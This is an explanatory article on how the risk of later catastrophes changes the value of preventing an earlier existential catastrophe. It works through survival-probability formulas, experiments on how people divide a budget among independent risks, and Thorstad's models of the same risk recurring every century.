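# How Later Risks Affect the Value of Preventing an Existential Catastrophe

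## How later risks enter the value of preventing a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that locks in a future of almost no value. Extinction here means the end of humanity with no descendants. Philosophers and economists usually calculate the value of making such a catastrophe less likely from the value of the future it would destroy. That future may be very large, since ten billion people living on Earth at any one time for another million years would have 10¹⁶ years of life between them. But preventing one catastrophe does not secure that future. Humanity may prevent a pandemic this century and destroy itself with a new weapon in the next, or it may last for a million years under a regime that makes most lives miserable. The value of preventing the pandemic therefore depends on later-stage risk, which is the chance that a later catastrophe destroys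 or spoils the future after humanity has avoided an earlier one.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity may go extinct. It may stagnate permanently, without ever developing most of the technology that is physically possible. It may develop that technology but use it to build a civilisation with a grave and permanent flaw. Or it may reach that stage with good prospects and then ruin them. Bostrom called this last class subsequent ruination, and it is a later-stage risk by definition.

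Bostrom's classes include some futures in which people survive. A flawed outcome is a future in which civilisation survives but achieves much less value than it could have, or negative value. The worst flawed outcomes are also existential catastrophes. A future worth a third of the best feasible one is a flawed outcome too, but it is hard to say that it has almost no value.

### What counts as a catastrophe

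In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why extinction alone is too narrow a notion. Some events would be about as bad as extinction without killing everyone. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world. Extinction also matters only if it is premature, since humanity will eventually die out anyway, if only through the heat death of the universe. And it would not be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* gave way to intelligent and sentient successors.

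These cases all involve a large loss of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. A conditional expected value is the same average, calculated on the assumption that a particular event happens. Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity. She measures the fraction against a baseline of immediate, painless human extinction, and thinks a threshold of either 50 or 90 per cent would be reasonable.

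Bostrom and others speak of a loss of humanity's "potential" rather than a loss of expected value. Greaves argues that the two are the same once "potential" is spelled out. Suppose that a world dictatorship has a 1 per cent chance of falling. The best future still possible is as good as it was before the dictators took over. If potential meant the best possible future, humanity would have lost none of it, even though nearly all the expected value had gone.

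Greaves also cautions that conditioning on an event can reveal damage the event did not cause. If a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent and its subjects later find out, the expected value of the future given their discovery is far lower than they had thought, but the discovery itself did no damage. She therefore asks what an event would cause, not merely what it would indicate. The same distinction matters when estimating the chance of surviving a later danger.

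Under her definition, extinction today is an existential catastrophe whether humanity's prospects are good or poor, because it removes all of the future's expected value. That expected value already takes later dangers into account. If humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving them, extinction today destroys a fiftieth of what it would destroy if the chance were 50 per cent. The value of preventing a catastrophe therefore depends on the size of the loss as well as the fraction of expected value lost.

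### The general sum

Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, writes that size as a sum over periods of time, for instance centuries:

V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)

P(t) is the probability that humanity survives to the end of period t. N(t) is the expected number of morally relevant beings in that period if it does, and Q(t) is the expected average value of their lives. If rᵢ is the risk of extinction in period i, given that humanity has survived to the start of that period, then P(t) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₜ).

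Writing the sum this way separates outcomes that the phrase "existential risk" groups together. Extinction sets P(t) to zero from some date onwards. A stable repressive world government leaves P(t) unchanged but makes Q(t) low or negative. If humanity never settles space, N(t) stays small. The sum relies on some independence assumptions, and Sittler says where they are doubtful. Settlements around distant stars would be both populous and hard to destroy all at once, so large populations and low risk would tend to go together. The simple sum then understates the value of the future.

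If the risk is 10 per cent this century and 50 per cent in the next, P(1) is 0.9 and P(2) is 0.45. Every later term in the sum also contains the factor 0.45, because humanity must survive the first two centuries to reach any later one.

### Two stages

This allows a much shorter formula. Let s₁ be the chance of getting through an earlier danger and s₂ the chance of then getting through a later one. Let F be the expected value of the future given that humanity gets through both, as a share of the best feasible future. If we ignore the value of the years between the two dangers,

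V = s₁ × s₂ × F

F is a conditional expected value, and any risks that remain after the later danger are inside it.

Suppose a policy raises s₁ by a small amount d. The value rises from s₁ × s₂ × F to (s₁ + d) × s₂ × F, a gain of d × s₂ × F. Similarly, raising s₂ by d adds d × s₁ × F. The value of working on one danger therefore depends on the chance of surviving the other.

If s₁ = 0.9, s₂ = 0.5 and F = 1, the future is worth 0.45. Raising s₁ by five percentage points, to 0.95, increases that to 0.475, a gain of 0.025. Raising s₂ by five points instead, to 0.55, increases it to 0.495, a gain of 0.045. If s₂ had started at 0.9, raising s₁ by five points would also have added 0.045. The policy against the earlier danger would then be worth 80 per cent more, even though the policy and the danger are the same, because more of the futures it saves would survive the later danger.

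s₂ is easy to leave out. Sittler's "trivial model" is V = (1 − R) × A, where A is the value of humanity reaching its full potential and R is the total risk of failing to do so. The formula is correct, but he warns that people may mistakenly use this century's risk as R. With the numbers above, R is 55 per cent. Using this century's 10 per cent instead would put the value of the future at 0.9 and the value of a five-point improvement in s₁ at 0.05, both twice the correct figure.

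The order of the two dangers does not matter, since s₁ × s₂ equals s₂ × s₁. Raising the lower survival chance helps more than raising the higher one by the same amount. The philosopher Adam Elga quantifies this in a comment on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum: if s₁ is the lower chance, a small gain in s₁ increases the chance of surviving both dangers by 100 × (s₂/s₁ − 1) per cent more than the same gain in s₂. He agrees that the difference is modest when both chances are above 90 per cent. In that case, it is at most about 11 per cent.

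The timing of the dangers can still matter for two reasons. First, the short formula leaves out the value of the years between them. If v is that value, measured in the same units as F, the full expression is V = s₁ × (v + s₂ × F), and raising s₁ by d adds d × (v + s₂ × F). If the interval is one century and the future beyond it has ten thousand equally good ones, v is 0.0001 and raising s₁ by five points adds 0.025005 instead of 0.025. If the future beyond it has only ten, v is 0.1 and the same increase adds 0.03. The order is therefore irrelevant only if most of the value lies beyond both dangers. Second, people alive today can probably do more about the dangers of this century than about those of the distant future, so a given sum of money may buy a larger increase in s₁ even where each point is worth less.

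### Points and proportions

All of these gains come from absolute reductions in risk. Cutting a 20 per cent risk to 19 per cent is an absolute reduction of one percentage point and a proportional reduction of 5 per cent, and the choice of measure can change which policy looks better. In the example, a five-point cut halves the earlier risk, from 10 to 5 per cent, but reduces the later one by only a tenth. Halving the earlier risk still gains 0.025, but halving the later one gains 0.225, nine times as much.

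Neither absolute nor proportional risk reduction is the right measure in general. The formula requires absolute changes because it multiplies survival probabilities. But Sittler, following unpublished work by the philosopher Toby Ord, thinks removing a percentage point of risk is much harder when few remain, and finds it plausible that a given effort removes a given fraction of a risk. If so, one should estimate the fraction first and then convert it into percentage points. Reducing the earlier risk by a fraction f is worth f × (1 − s₁) × s₂ × F.

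Equal proportional cuts in risk are equally good in a related case, where several layers of defence protect against a single catastrophe. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers: people can prevent the catastrophe, respond before it becomes global, or make sure that some of them survive it. A threat must get past every layer to cause extinction. If the layers fail with probabilities of 20, 50 and 10 per cent, and the probabilities multiply, the total risk is 1 per cent, and halving any one of them reduces it to 0.5 per cent. The EA Forum wiki entry *Defense in depth* draws this conclusion for layers in general. The conclusion does not apply to separate catastrophes, because any one of them is enough to end the future. The chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each, so halving the larger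 risk raises it more.

### Which comparisons later risk changes

Later risk lowers the value of all work on the earlier danger by the same factor. Whether this should change anyone's priorities depends on the alternative. In the table, d is a gain in a survival chance, e is a gain in F, and B is a benefit that does not depend on the long future, such as saving people from malaria now. The third row splits the earlier stage into two independent risks with survival chances a and b, so s₁ = a × b.

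| Options compared | Ratio of their values | Effect of a lower s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Raising s₁, or a near-term benefit | d × s₂ × F to B | Favours the near-term benefit |
| Raising s₁, or raising s₂ by the same amount | s₂ to s₁ | Favours raising s₂ |
| Raising a, or raising b by the same amount | b to a | None |
| Raising s₁, or raising F | d × F to e × s₁ | None |

As the last row shows, a low chance of surviving the later risk is not a reason to favor improving the futures that survive over preventing an earlier catastrophe, because an improvement in F is also worth nothing if the later catastrophe happens. William MacAskill and Philip Trammell address this choice with a model of survival and flourishing that multiplies the chance of surviving by the value given survival.

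Later risk can make the most difference when the value of preventing a catastrophe is compared with near-term benefits. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad (2023) reworks Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's 2017 estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme. They assumed the programme would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its size and that 10¹⁶ life-years were at stake, and they left out other existential risks. On one of their three estimates of how often such catastrophes happen, the programme costs $18 to $50 per life-year.

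Thorstad includes the other risks in the calculation. If the programme reduces biological risk only in this century, a life-year costs between $35,000 and $100,000 when the risk from all causes is 20 per cent per century, and between $1,800 and $5,000 when it is 1 per cent. Part of the increase over the original estimate comes from confining the programme's effect to one century, but later risk alone accounts for the twentyfold gap between the two ranges. His benchmark for the best global health work stays at about $100 per life-year in both cases. The figures depend heavily on the assumption that the risk never falls.

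This conflicts with the common assumption, described in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), that the higher a risk is, the more important it is to mitigate it. Thorstad disputes that assumption in "High Risk, Low Reward", using a model in which the same danger recurs every century. In the two-stage formula, d × s₂ × F, a high *later* risk lowers the value of reducing the earlier risk by a point. A high *earlier* risk does not, because s₁ does not appear in the formula, and it may well make that reduction easier to achieve. Someone who thinks the whole of the coming millennium is dangerous believes both risks are high, and cannot tell from that alone whether the case for acting now is strong or weak.

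### Where the formula can fail

The results above hold only under four assumptions, and the most fragile is probably independence. The chance of surviving both dangers always equals s₁ times the chance of surviving the later one *given* survival of the earlier. But the particular futures a policy saves may not be typical. A world that avoids war only because of a last-minute intervention may be more prone to conflict than one that was never close to war. If futures saved from one catastrophe later survive with probability 0.5, and futures saved from another with probability 0.8, then cutting the risk of the latter by one percentage point is worth 1.6 times as much as cutting the risk of the former by the same amount, and s₂ no longer cancels out of the ranking of earlier risks. The EA Forum wiki entry *Total existential risk* gives artificial intelligence as an example of a risk that may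 be more likely in worlds with high potential.

A policy may also have a lasting effect on later risk. Sittler reports Ord's suggestion that experience with nuclear arms control might help with other dangers, and that stable institutions for handling risks could be useful for a very long time. Even small effects of this kind matter a lot. In the example, a policy that adds five points to s₁ and one point to s₂ is worth 0.0345 instead of 0.025. A policy that adds five points to s₁ but subtracts three from s₂ lowers the value of the future from 0.45 to 0.4465.

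The formula assigns zero value to what comes after a catastrophe. If survivors rebuild, or another intelligent species eventually replaces humanity, the aftermath has an expected value c, and raising s₁ by d is worth only d × (s₂ × F − c). Later risk then matters even more, because it reduces s₂ × F and may leave c unchanged. If a catastrophe creates enormous suffering, c is negative, and preventing the catastrophe is worth more than the formula implies.

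Finally, under the formula, survival is better than extinction only if F is positive. Greaves notes that some people dispute that F is positive because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, and others because of what humans do to other animals. If F is negative, every gain calculated above becomes a loss of the same size, and a high later risk of extinction makes that loss smaller.

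## Several independent disasters and one budget

In the two-stage model, raising the chance of surviving a danger by one percentage point is worth most for the danger that humanity is least likely to survive. That is not enough to decide how to spend money, because a funder can split a budget among many dangers and may buy much more safety against some than others. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, work out the best split for a set of independent risks and test whether people can find it by intuition.

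### Finding the best split

Two numbers describe each risk i in the model. The baseline survival probability sᵢ is the chance that humanity survives the risk if the funder spends nothing on it. The addressability aᵢ is how much that chance would rise if the funder spent the whole budget on the risk. If the funder spends a share vᵢ of the budget on it, the chance of survival becomes sᵢ + aᵢ × vᵢ, so half the budget buys half the improvement. In the model, even the whole budget is not enough to eliminate any one risk.

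The funder wants humanity to survive all of the risks. If they are independent, so that surviving one makes surviving another neither more nor less likely, the quantity to maximise is the product

S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

where the shares v₁ to vₙ add up to 1. A later-stage risk that the funder can do nothing about again cancels out of the comparison. If she can do something about it, it belongs in the product with the others.

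The best split depends only on the ratio cᵢ = sᵢ / aᵢ, which Elga and colleagues call the risk's complacency. A high ratio means that humanity will probably survive the risk anyway, or that money does little to reduce it. The ratio is also the number of budgets it would take to raise the chance of survival from zero to its baseline. If the baseline is 0.6 and one budget adds 0.3, the complacency is 2.

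The reason why this ratio matters takes only a little algebra. Each factor sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ equals aᵢ × (cᵢ + vᵢ), so

S = (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ) × (c₁ + v₁) × (c₂ + v₂) × … × (cₙ + vₙ)

Spending does not change the addressabilities, so only the sums cᵢ + vᵢ matter. Their total is fixed at all the complacencies plus the budget, and the product of positive numbers with a fixed total is largest when the numbers are equal. The funder should therefore make the sums as equal as she can. She first spends only on the risk with the lowest complacency, until its sum reaches the next lowest complacency. She then spends on both risks, keeping their sums equal, until they reach the third lowest, and continues in this way until the money runs out.

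Suppose the money reaches k risks, whose average complacency is c̄. Each of them gets

vᵢ = 1/k + (c̄ − cᵢ)

and all the others get nothing. In other words, a funded risk gets an equal share, plus or minus the difference between its complacency and the average. To find k, the funder takes the largest number of risks, counting up from the lowest complacency, for which the last one still gets a positive amount.

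For example, suppose humanity has a 0.5 chance of surviving a pandemic and a 0.6 chance of surviving a nuclear war, and that spending the whole budget on either one would raise that chance by 0.3. The complacencies are 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 for the pandemic and 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the war, with an average of 1.83. The pandemic therefore gets 1/2 + (1.83 − 1.67), or about two thirds of the budget, and the war gets the other third.

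| Share spent on the pandemic | Chance of surviving the pandemic | Chance of surviving the war | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| One third | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Half | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.4875 |
| Two thirds | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| All | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

With no spending, the chance of surviving both would be 0.30. Most of the gain comes from spending the money at all, however it is divided, and an even split lowers the chance of surviving both by only a quarter of a percentage point compared with the best split. The best split makes the two survival chances equal here only because the addressabilities are equal. If the budget could add 0.36 to the chance of surviving the war, both complacencies would be 1.67 and an even split would be best, with survival chances of 0.65 and 0.78.

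An even split can also be a bad mistake. Suppose the baselines are 0.1 for the pandemic and 0.8 for the war, and the whole budget would add 0.15 to either. The complacencies are then 0.67 and 5.33. With two risks, the funder should split the budget only if the complacencies differ by less than 1, so here the pandemic should get all of it. The chance of surviving both is then 0.2, compared with 0.153 under an even split.

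Elga and colleagues illustrate the effect of the baseline with two catastrophes, one that humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving and another that it has a 40 per cent chance of surviving. The chance of surviving both is 1.6 per cent. Raising the 4 per cent to 9 increases this to 3.6 per cent (9% × 40%), while raising the 40 per cent to 80 increases it to only 3.2 per cent (4% × 80%). The five-point improvement is better than the forty-point one because it more than doubles one of the factors, while the other improvement only doubles the other factor. If each improvement would use the same whole budget, a funder who could divide that budget would do better still by spending 60 per cent of it on the deadlier catastrophe. The survival chances would then be 7 and 56 per cent, and the chance of surviving both would be 3.92 per cent.

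### Eliminating a risk

The model leaves out cases in which the money is enough to eliminate a risk, but the product formula still applies to them. Eliminating a risk removes its factor sᵢ from the product, so overall survival rises from S to S / sᵢ. With the baselines of 0.5 and 0.6, eliminating the pandemic risk raises overall survival from 0.3 to 0.6, and eliminating the war risk raises it to 0.5.

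The size of a risk matters much more when eliminating it than when cutting it by a small fixed amount. With independent risks of 10 per cent and 1 per cent, cutting a tenth of a percentage point from the larger risk is worth 10 per cent more than cutting the same amount from the smaller, since 0.99 / 0.9 = 1.1. But eliminating the larger risk raises overall survival by 0.099, eleven times the 0.009 gained by eliminating the smaller. Nearly all of that difference arises because the larger risk has ten times as many percentage points to remove, and the rest because each point is worth 10 per cent more. Cutting both risks by any equal proportion, such as half, gives the same ratio of eleven.

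The value of eliminating one risk also depends on what happens to the others. Eliminating the risk of war adds 0.2 to the probability of survival if the pandemic risk stays as it is, but 0.4 if the pandemic risk is already gone. Eliminating both adds 0.7, which is more than the total of 0.5 from adding the separate gains of 0.3 for pandemics and 0.2 for war. A funder who values each project assuming the other risks stay the same may therefore undervalue a programme that deals with all of them.

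A small risk can deserve funding first if it is cheap enough to eliminate. Suppose humanity has a 0.9 chance of surviving the war, and a fifth of the budget would raise this to 1. Spending the whole budget on the pandemic would raise the chance of surviving it from 0.5 to 0.7, giving an overall survival chance of 0.63. Spending a fifth on the war and the rest on the pandemic gives 0.66. Any more money for the war would be wasted, because survival of the war would already be certain.

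### How people divide the budget

In November 2023, Elga and colleagues recruited 1,199 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants, and analysed data from the 783 who completed the experiment and passed a check trial. Each participant played the executive director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk, with a hypothetical $100 million to divide between preventing three independent disasters. The instructions gave the probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. The aim was to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen. Each participant solved six of 120 problems, which the researchers had constructed so that the correct answers ranged from spending everything on one risk to splitting the money evenly.

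The participants spread the money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if three risks get a third each. The optimal allocations had a mean entropy of 0.83, about the same as a split of 60, 35 and 5 per cent. The participants' allocations had a mean of 1.03, about the same as a split of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Averaging might explain some of the difference. If the researchers calculated entropy from the average answer to each problem, people who each put everything on a different risk would look like people who split the money evenly.

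Participants correctly spent more on risks with higher addressability, but they responded much less to baseline survival. Elga and colleagues measured this by fitting a rule that scores each risk and turns the scores into shares of the budget. The score rises with addressability and falls with baseline survival, and each has its own weight instead of being combined in a ratio. The weights that best matched the participants' allocations were 2.39 for addressability and 0.97 for baseline survival, compared with 2.98 and 3.63 for the optimal allocations. So participants gave addressability about 80 per cent of the weight it should have had, and baseline survival only about a quarter. These percentages are rough, since the rule only approximates the optimal allocations, but the difference between them is large.

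Elga and colleagues found that the participants' answers did not fit the hypothesis that they had misunderstood the problem and were maximising the sum of the survival chances instead of the product. Participants doing that would have put all the money on the most addressable risk in every problem.

Experiment 2, in January 2024, tested whether a better presentation would help. New participants solved the same 120 problems in one of two versions. In the first, which 797 people completed successfully, the instructions gave the baseline chance of *avoiding* each disaster, the amount the whole budget would add, and the resulting total. In the second, which 492 people completed successfully, the instructions also gave the factor by which the whole budget would multiply the baseline chance. This factor equals 1 + 1/cᵢ, so these participants could rank the risks by complacency without division.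 The analysis covers 2,072 people across both experiments.

Neither version improved the allocations. The average answers were very similar to those in Experiment 1 (correlations of 0.83 and 0.90). Their correlation with the optimal allocations was 0.52 in both versions, compared with 0.74 in Experiment 1, and the fitted weight on baseline survival fell to 0.34 and 0.40. The multiplying factor seems to have confused people, since 59 per cent of the recruits in that version failed the check trial, compared with about a third in the others. Those who passed were presumably better than average at the task, but they still did not use the ratio well.

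The paper also reports paired tests that found no difference in mean allocations between the versions. These tests could not have found a difference, because the three shares in each problem add up to 1 and so always average a third. The correlations and the fitted weights are better evidence that the presentation had little effect.

Elga and colleagues think it is a mistake to present projects one at a time with their risk reduction per dollar. They suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets instead, each labelled with its effect on the total risk. This seems sensible because nobody would have to do the multiplication by intuition, but the experiments did not test it.

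It is also unclear how well the results apply to real budgets. The participants were not policymakers, and each disaster was described by little more than a pair of numbers. Elga and colleagues acknowledge that linear returns are unrealistic, because the first million dollars spent on a problem usually achieves more than the hundredth. Diminishing returns are a reason to spread money out, so the participants may have been following a habit that works reasonably well elsewhere. The statistical tests also compare participants' allocations with the best allocation, but do not measure how much survival probability people gave up. As the table above shows, an allocation can be some way from the best one and reduce the probability of survival very little.

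### When every risk is small

The problems in the experiments are set in an extremely dangerous world. When Elga posted a summary of the paper on the EA Forum, Vasco Grilo commented that the disasters in its sample problem have probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 per cent. The chance of surviving all three is less than 0.08 per cent. Grilo thinks humanity's real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term is close to 100 per cent, and that the multiplication therefore hardly matters.

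His argument uses two risks, r₁ and r₂. If spending reduces them by x₁ and x₂, the chance of surviving both rises by

(1 − r₂) × x₁ + (1 − r₁) × x₂ + x₁ × x₂

If neither risk is above 10 per cent, the terms in brackets are close to 1, and the last product is negligible for small reductions, so the gain is roughly x₁ + x₂. Ignoring diminishing returns, Grilo would therefore spend all the money on whichever risk falls by the most percentage points per dollar.

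The complacency formula supports him. If humanity has a 0.9 chance of surviving a risk, no amount of money can add more than 0.1, so if the budget cannot eliminate the risk, its complacency is above 9. Small risks have complacencies at least this large, and the complacencies of two small risks will rarely be within one budget of each other. Suppose the baselines are 0.95 and 0.96, and the whole budget would add 0.02 to the lower one or 0.018 to the higher one. The complacencies are 47.5 and 53.3, so all the money should go to the risk with the lower baseline, even though the two look almost equally good. If a funder should divide her money among several small risks, the reason is probably diminishing returns.

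Elga agrees that the baseline makes very little difference when all the risks are very close to zero. He adds that Ord made the same point in an appendix to *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk. But the difference grows with the risks. Elga's example uses risks of 10 and 1 per cent, as in the comparison above. The baseline then makes a difference of 10 per cent. If the larger risk were 20 per cent, the difference would be about 24 per cent.

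A 10 per cent difference is too small to decide many real choices, because estimates of how much risk a programme would remove are probably wrong by much more than that. Ord's estimates put the main risks in this range. According to a review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he estimates the existential risk from artificial intelligence over the next 100 years at one in ten, and the total risk at one in six. If the risks are independent, humanity has about a 93 per cent chance of surviving all of them except AI. A small cut in the risk from AI is then worth only about 3 per cent more than an equal cut in the other risks taken together. The baseline matters much more if the risk from AI is 50 per cent and no other risk exceeds 3 per cent. A small cut in the risk from AI is then worth at least 94 per cent more than an equal cut in any other.

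If Grilo is right about the size of the risks, neglecting baseline survival, as the participants did, would do little harm in practice. Spreading the money too evenly could still greatly reduce what it achieves. If a budget could take 2 percentage points off one small risk or 0.2 points off another, an even split would remove only 1.1 points in total, a little over half of what the funder could achieve by spending it all on the first. A preprint on a related problem, *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, uses risks of 2.5, 5 and 10 per cent over 100 trials, so people may make mistakes with small risks too.

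Grilo's approximation can also fail when there are many small risks. Suppose humanity faces twenty independent risks of 5 per cent each. Because the baselines are equal, they give no reason to prioritise one risk over another, and Grilo's advice about where to spend the money still holds. But the chance of surviving all twenty is only 36 per cent, and cutting one risk by a percentage point raises that chance by 0.38 points instead of one.

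## The same danger in every later century

Some dangers remain after humanity has survived them. After a century without nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, nuclear weapons and the knowledge of how to start a pandemic would still exist. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), Thorstad calculates the value of reducing risk now if the same risk returns in every later century. He challenges what he calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. Many people who accept this thesis also think the risk is very high. Thorstad argues that these beliefs are in tension, because if the risk stays high, humanity can expect only a short future even if it avoids catastrophe now.

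### The Simple Model

Riley Harris, in a *Summary* of the paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, credits the basic model to Ord and to *The expected value of the long-term future*, the source of the general sum given earlier. Thorstad calls it the Simple Model. Every century that humanity survives has the same value v, the risk per century r never changes, and every catastrophe is an extinction with nothing of value after it. The expected value of the future is then

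V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20 per cent, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

The main result follows from the two-stage formula. If humanity survives this century, it gets the century's value v and then faces a future exactly like the one it faced before, worth V. Together these come to v + v(1 − r)/r, which simplifies to v/r. So the chance of surviving the present danger is 1 − r, and survival is worth v/r. A policy that removes a fraction f of this century's risk, and has no effect on later risk, raises the chance of survival by f × r. The gain is

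f × r × v/r = f × v

The level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. Removing all of it is worth exactly one century. The value of the future rises from 4v to 5v if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and from 999v to 1,000v if it is 0.1 per cent. Harris explains that the future is probably short when the risk is high, and that there is little risk to remove when it is low.

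One century of human life is still worth a lot. Ten billion people live 10¹² years of life in a century, so a policy that removes a trillionth of this century's risk saves one expected life-year, and Thorstad is right that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more. But a policy that removes 1 per cent of the risk saves ten billion expected life-years. Even at his benchmark of $100 per life-year for the best global health work, that would justify spending up to a trillion dollars. The Simple Model therefore gives good reason to doubt that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but little reason to oppose spending more on it than the world does now. Thorstad accepts that such work could be quite valuable.

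### Fractions and percentage points

Cutting this century's risk by an absolute amount d raises the chance of surviving the century by d, so the cut is worth d × v/r, and r no longer cancels.

| Risk per century | Value of the future | Removing a tenth of this century's risk | Removing 0.1 percentage points of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 0.1v | 0.005v |
| 2% | 49v | 0.1v | 0.05v |
| 0.2% | 499v | 0.1v | 0.5v |

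The two columns on the right differ because r determines both this century's risk and the length of the future beyond it. When r is ten times higher, a policy that removes a tenth of the risk removes ten times as many percentage points, but each point is worth a tenth as much, so the policy's value stays the same. A policy that removes a fixed number of points is worth a tenth as much. The level of r therefore shouldn't matter to someone who thinks a given effort removes a given fraction of a risk, but someone who thinks it removes a given number of points should value that effort less when r is high.

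As in the two-stage formula, only later risk reduces the value of acting now. If the risk is r₁ in this century and r₂ in every later one, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v × r₁/r₂. With r₁ at 20 per cent and r₂ at 1 per cent, removing a tenth is worth 2v, twenty times the figure in the Simple Model. The Simple Model sets r₁ equal to r₂, so under it a pessimist about this century must be equally pessimistic about every later one. The estimates Thorstad cites as examples of pessimism, Ord's one in six and the median of 19 per cent from a 2008 conference at Oxford, cover only the period up to 2100.

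### A future that gets better

Later centuries may have more people, with longer and happier lives. Thorstad shows that if the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as the present one, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v/r instead of f × v. If it is worth N² times as much, the figure is f × v × (2 − r)/r². He also works out the case of N³. The table gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk. Thorstad does not say how many centuries would count as astronomical, so the last column uses an arbitrary threshold of a thousand and gives the level of r at which each model reaches it.

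| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% | Reaches 1,000v at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | Never |
| Linear (N) | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v | r = 0.01% |
| Quadratic (N²) | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v | r = 1.4% |
| Cubic (N³) | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v | r = 8.2% |

Growth restores a very high value to the policy, but at a risk r of 20 per cent per century, even cubic growth makes it worth only about sixty centuries. Faster growth also makes the policy's value depend more on r. Lowering r from 20 to 0.2 per cent multiplies that value by a hundred under linear growth and by about eleven thousand under quadratic growth.

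One would expect cubic growth if humanity settled space in every direction at a constant speed. Thorstad doubts that this will happen, and adds that it would have to start soon. His point about timing is strong. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, the centuries around the thirteenth from now contribute most to the cubic total. Humanity has only an 11 per cent chance of surviving the first ten, so an expansion that began in a thousand years would come too late in most of the futures that the policy saves.

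The value of preventing an extinction also depends on how fast humanity settles space. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad examines a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who compares spending a million dollars on near-term health with spending it on a better chance of surviving the next thousand years. If humanity then spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, the long-term option is better as long as the risk of extinction is below about 1.3 per cent per century. If settlers instead need a thousand years to fill one planet before moving on to the next, five light-years away, as Thorstad assumes, the risk has to be below about 0.15 per cent. The population also may not grow at all. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and no more than twenty to thirty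 billion people are ever born after today, even without an extinction.

Exponential growth makes the model unstable. With a risk of 20 per cent per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.6v if value grows by 20 per cent per century. If value grows by 25 per cent per century, which is only about 0.2 per cent a year, the gain is infinite. Thorstad replies that no economist expects exponential growth to continue for ever. Income per head growing at 2.1 per cent a year would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. That is a good reason to reject the infinite answer, but the finite answer still depends on when growth stops.

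### Reductions that last

A policy might also lower the risk in later centuries. Removing *all* of the risk for the next N centuries is worth N × v in the Simple Model, so even an institution that kept humanity perfectly safe for five hundred years would add only five centuries of value. If a policy removes a fraction f of the risk in every century for ever, the risk per century becomes (1 − f) × r and the gain is

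f/(1 − f) × v/r

If the risk is 20 per cent per century, removing a tenth of it in every century is worth five ninths of a century, and removing nine tenths is worth 45 centuries. If the risk is 0.2 per cent, the same policies are worth about 56 and 4,500 centuries. The gain grows without limit as the fraction of risk removed approaches 1, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that would eliminate existential risk permanently.

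Harris adds that bringing the risk down to a given level is worth about the same wherever it starts. Lowering it permanently to 0.1 per cent is worth 995 centuries if it starts at 20 per cent and 950 if it starts at 2 per cent. Reaching 0.1 per cent from 20 per cent takes much more work, though, because it means removing 99.5 per cent of the risk instead of 95 per cent.

Thorstad mostly tests his extensions one at a time, but they have a larger effect when combined. With a risk of 20 per cent per century and linear growth, the future is worth 20v. Removing nine tenths of the risk in every century raises that to 2,450v, which is more than fifty times the gain without growth. However, the effect would have to last for tens of thousands of years, and it is hard to think of anything people could set up today that would last that long.

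Thorstad thinks that a common way of stating risks hides this difficulty. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives, because Earth could support 10¹⁶ more lives over the next billion years. The risk in this calculation is cumulative, meaning the chance of at least one catastrophe in the whole period. If the risk per century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. For humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of lasting a billion years, r has to be below about two in a million. A tiny reduction in cumulative risk may therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, including in later centuries that nobody alive today can do much about.

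### Risks the policy does not touch

Most programmes address only one source of risk. In the same paper, Thorstad divides the risk per century into b, the risk from biological catastrophes, and n, the background risk from everything else. Removing a fraction f of the biological risk in this century is worth f × v × b/(b + n). This formula explains the twentyfold gap between the costs given earlier for Millett and Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity programme.

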